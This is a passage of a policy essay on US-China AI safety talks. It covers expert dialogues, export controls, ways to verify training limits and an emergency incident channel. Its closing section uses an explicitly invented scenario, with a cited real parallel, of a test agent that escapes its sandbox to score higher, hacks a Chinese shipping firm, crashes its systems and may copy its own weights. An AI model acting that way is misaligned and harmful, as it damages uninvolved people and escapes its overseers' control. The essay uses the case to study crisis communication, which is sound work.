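Experts were discussing military AI in private long before the Geneva talks. The dialogue between Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, which has now held 14 rounds, began five years before the Lima statement. Such talks can help prepare an official agreement. Participants learn what the other side means by a phrase such as "human control", drop proposals that would never pass, and brief officials at home who have had no such conversations themselves. The US and Chinese governments could then agree in 2024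 on a sentence whose meaning their advisers had already explored.

That account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing and a shared subject. The United States had already adopted the rule for its own forces in its 2022 nuclear review, and in early May 2024, days before Geneva, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. So American diplomats did not need Brookings to give them the idea. The private dialogue more likely helped on the Chinese side, where the Foreign Ministry depends on university experts. Similar wording in the record of an early round, or a Chinese official crediting the dialogue, would make the case much stronger.

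The statement's influence on experts since 2024 is easier to trace than their influence on it. Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre, has proposed extending the statement to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the procedures would have to specify which uses are acceptable. They could, for example, require a second source of evidence before anyone acts on an AI system's warning of an attack.

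Track 1.5 talks would suit this more detailed work because it needs both government officials, who could change a military procedure, and the people who know how an AI model fails, who are mostly at companies and universities.

### The case for starting small

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". According to Concordia AI's summary, she argues for a smaller one because of two dangers that neither country can remove alone: AI gives small groups abilities in hacking and biology that only states used to have, and a malfunctioning system may look like a deliberate attack. A paper from Tsinghua University makes the second point about computer networks, where rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled incident for intentional escalation.

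Distrust strengthens this second argument. Rivals assume the worst about a strange intrusion, while friendly governments would give each other time to explain, so rivals have more to gain from a quick and credible explanation. Xiao therefore asks for modest measures: exchanges between technical staff on testing, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency, agreement on terms, and a way to communicate about incidents.

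Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder China and the United States each seek security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. Cai supports cooperation on a limited list of dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, provided that exchanges are mutual and poorer countries have a part in global governance. Cai adds that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone had defined. Cai also objects to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists, a position that would rule out much of current American policy.

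On that last point, Cai's position is hard to reconcile with the American case for narrow talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes keeping export controls out of the talks and holding any discussion of chips separately. The two sides would share tools for a short list of risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust. Sun, by contrast, sees mutually acceptable red lines as the key to progress on nuclear risks.

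The Brookings order seems more workable. Two governments can compare tests while they disagree about chips, but a red line is of little use until both can tell when someone has crossed it. However, small steps may never lead to large ones, and officials could spend years exchanging test questions while the models become too capable for the tests to measure.

Former American officials make a similar argument from experience. Steve Kelly, who worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, wrote with two colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. In October 2025, delegates at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' dialogue in Beijing, some of them former officials, had likewise asked for separate talks on loss of control, and neither proposal assumes goodwill.

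### Why sceptics expect little

Sceptics can cite the American government's own statements about its aims. Bessent told an interviewer the day after Shenzhen that a technological lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. A government that sees its lead as protection has little reason to accept a limit that would let a rival catch up. Bessent answered that human control of major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". That is true of nuclear launches, which no president wants to hand to a machine, but doubtful for drones, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

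#### Export controls

American chip controls are the most concrete obstacle. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy under licence. Washington defends the controls on security grounds, while TC260 lists them among the risks to AI safety.

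The timing seemed to confirm what Chinese commentators had predicted. According to Asia Times (2026), many of them said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. Chinese officials who hold this view will see an American proposal to slow down or inspect advanced AI as another export control.

Brookings suggests setting the issue aside, but that is harder now that trade negotiators run the AI talks. Analysts at Fudan University expected this change to pull the dialogue towards trade-related questions such as export controls. They also saw an advantage, because the trade teams meet often and their channel is fairly stable. By September the teams had met eight times, whereas the diplomats who went to Geneva never held a second round. But the channel may close if trade peace breaks down. The current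 truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

#### Mismatched agencies and suspended talks

The change did not settle who should attend. In Geneva, American specialists in AI risk met a delegation led by diplomats responsible for the overall relationship. The trade teams are better matched in rank, but neither the US Treasury nor China's Commerce Ministry tests models. American negotiators can bring in CAISI, while their Chinese counterparts have to choose among CAICT, the network emergency centre and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, none of which can make commitments for the others.

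If Beijing values the talks mainly for the relationship, it can also suspend them to show displeasure about another issue. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan and AI in the same conversation. A dialogue can survive being suspended, but an emergency line is little use if one side may stop answering it during a crisis.

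#### Fear of revealing capabilities

Safety talks also require each side to describe what its models can do. If an American official tells Chinese officials that a new model found an unknown flaw in a banking system, they learn that such a model exists and roughly how capable it is. They may also learn where to look for the flaw. China faces a similar problem. If it tells the United States that a Chinese model escaped its operators' control, it reveals a weakness in both the model and its supervision.

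This is the sceptics' best argument against broad technical exchange, and it explains why useful cooperation may remain limited. But it applies less to some items on Xiao's list. Officials can agree on what "loss of control" means without revealing a capability, and they can rehearse an emergency using a hypothetical model.

### What each side could check

To verify an agreement, each side needs evidence that does not depend on the other's word. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and later treaties let inspectors visit bases. AI is harder to check in these ways because a model is a set of files that somebody can copy onto a few drives, and a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions.

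Possible agreements differ in how much verification they need:

| What it would take | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A shared vocabulary; exchanges on testing; human control of nuclear launch | The exchange is itself the result, or each side wants the rule for its own sake |
| Checks from outside | Safeguards on released models; keeping a dangerous model's weights private; no cyberattacks on each other's data centres | Outsiders can test a public model, and victims usually notice an attack |
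| Inspection | Limits on training; safety tests before release; a ban on self-improving systems; human approval of military strikes | The evidence is inside laboratories, data centres or weapons |

The nuclear statement belongs in the first row because it commits each side to something it would do anyway. Neither country could check the other's launch procedures, but a leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would lose control of his own forces. The statement mainly reassures each side, and it gives officials a text to build on.

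American and British institutes have already tested the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which required neither an agreement nor China's permission. Chinese testers have more difficulty testing the leading American models, which are closed and mostly unavailable in mainland China. An agreement that relied on outside testing would therefore expose Chinese developers to more scrutiny than American ones, and Cai's demand for mutual exchange would be difficult to meet. The difficulty with a ban on cyberattacks would be proving who was responsible for an attack.

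#### How an inspection might work

If the two governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train any single model, each would first declare its advanced chips and their locations. In one proposed method, developers would save copies of a model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors would later choose a stretch of the training at random. The developer would repeat that stretch on a secure machine, and the result should closely match the next saved copy. The inspectors could confirm the record without taking a copy of the model away.

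The method would catch a developer who lied about a declared training run, but it would miss a second run on undeclared chips. The method therefore depends on its first step, an accurate count of chips.

Export controls make that count much harder to obtain. A full Chinese declaration would show Washington which chips had arrived despite its restrictions and how far China's own industry had progressed. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". An accurate count would give American officials better information than that estimate, and they could use it to target the next round of controls. Beijing would also be suspicious of monitoring devices built into chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain possible hidden access in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

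Even inspections may not be able to verify the military pledge that Bessent described. An inspector could watch an officer approve a drone strike in a demonstration, but the army could load different software the next day. Unlike with the nuclear rule, each side would also have a reason to break this pledge in wartime.

### An agent breaks into a foreign company

The incident channel needs less than any of this, but it still has to work under pressure. Two months after announcing the channel, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The case and procedure that follow are invented.

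In a hypothetical incident, an American developer is testing an unreleased agent on a programming task, and the agent works out that it could score higher with data stored elsewhere. It leaves its test environment, breaks into the servers of a shipping company in Ningbo, copies some files and crashes the booking system. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July 2026, and TC260 warned two months later that an agent with a legitimate goal might launch an attack by itself. In this scenario, the channel is assumed to connect a duty officer at the US Treasury with one on China's trade team, because those teams held the talks that led to it.

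The shipping company finds the intrusion and, if it is serious, usually has to report it to the Chinese authorities within four hours. The American developer has no general duty to tell the federal government, so Beijing may know about the attack before Washington knows that an American company caused it. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American IP addresses and would first suspect American intelligence.

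**Deciding to call.** In the best case, the developer alerts CAISI at once, CAISI tells the Treasury, and the Treasury officer calls Beijing. But the officer must first decide whether a crashed booking system is serious enough to justify a call. The original American proposal covered threats to national security, which might not include such a crash. A low threshold would fill the line with trivial warnings, while a high one would exclude the ambiguous cases in which an explanation is most useful. If the Chinese officer calls first and asks whether the attack is American, the Treasury may be unable to answer until it finds the company responsible.

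The American officer would have to admit that an AI agent from the United States was responsible. The Chinese side would also need to know when the break-in happened, which network addresses the agent used, how it got in, and whether the developer has stopped it. The Americans could withhold the model's weights, its instructions and the design of the test. Disclosing how the agent got in would be the most awkward part, since American agencies might have preferred to keep the flaw it used secret.

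Chinese officials would have to say which machines the agent reached and whether the intrusion is continuing, which would reveal how well they can monitor their own networks. If the shipping company also works for the navy, they may prefer to say nothing, and the Americans could then miss part of the damage.

A spy agency whose operation had failed could also blame a runaway AI agent. The Chinese side can test the American explanation in two ways. First, they can check whether the warning includes traces of the intrusion that their own investigators had not yet found, since a spy agency would rarely give those away. Second, they can check whether the activity stops when the Americans say it will. Neither test is conclusive, and if either government used the channel even once to cover an espionage operation, the other would have little reason to believe later warnings.

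If the American AI agent ran only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut it down. If it copied its own weights to Ningbo, Chinese engineers now have an unreleased American model. Washington would ask them to delete it but could never confirm that they had. An American official who foresaw this might consult lawyers and intelligence agencies before warning Beijing, which would delay the warning during the hours when it would help most.

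The call might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. The September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), but a duty officer who needs several ministries' permission to reply will be slow on any line. Written messages would help with translation. The "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow began as a teleprinter, which gave each side time to read carefully before answering.

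The channel would work less well for an incident that began with a Chinese open-weight model. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But if criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, Beijing may learn of the attack from the news. It could not stop the model, and it might deny that the model was China's responsibility. Most leading American models are closed, so their developers can monitor how people use them, and Washington would probably have more to report than Beijing. American officials may come to resent that imbalance.

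The two governments could find most of these faults before a real emergency by running the exercises that Xiao proposed. To rehearse the Ningbo case, each would have to name the official who answers and decide in advance what counts as serious and what that official may say. The exercise could use a fictional model and company, so neither government would have to reveal anything about its own models or companies.
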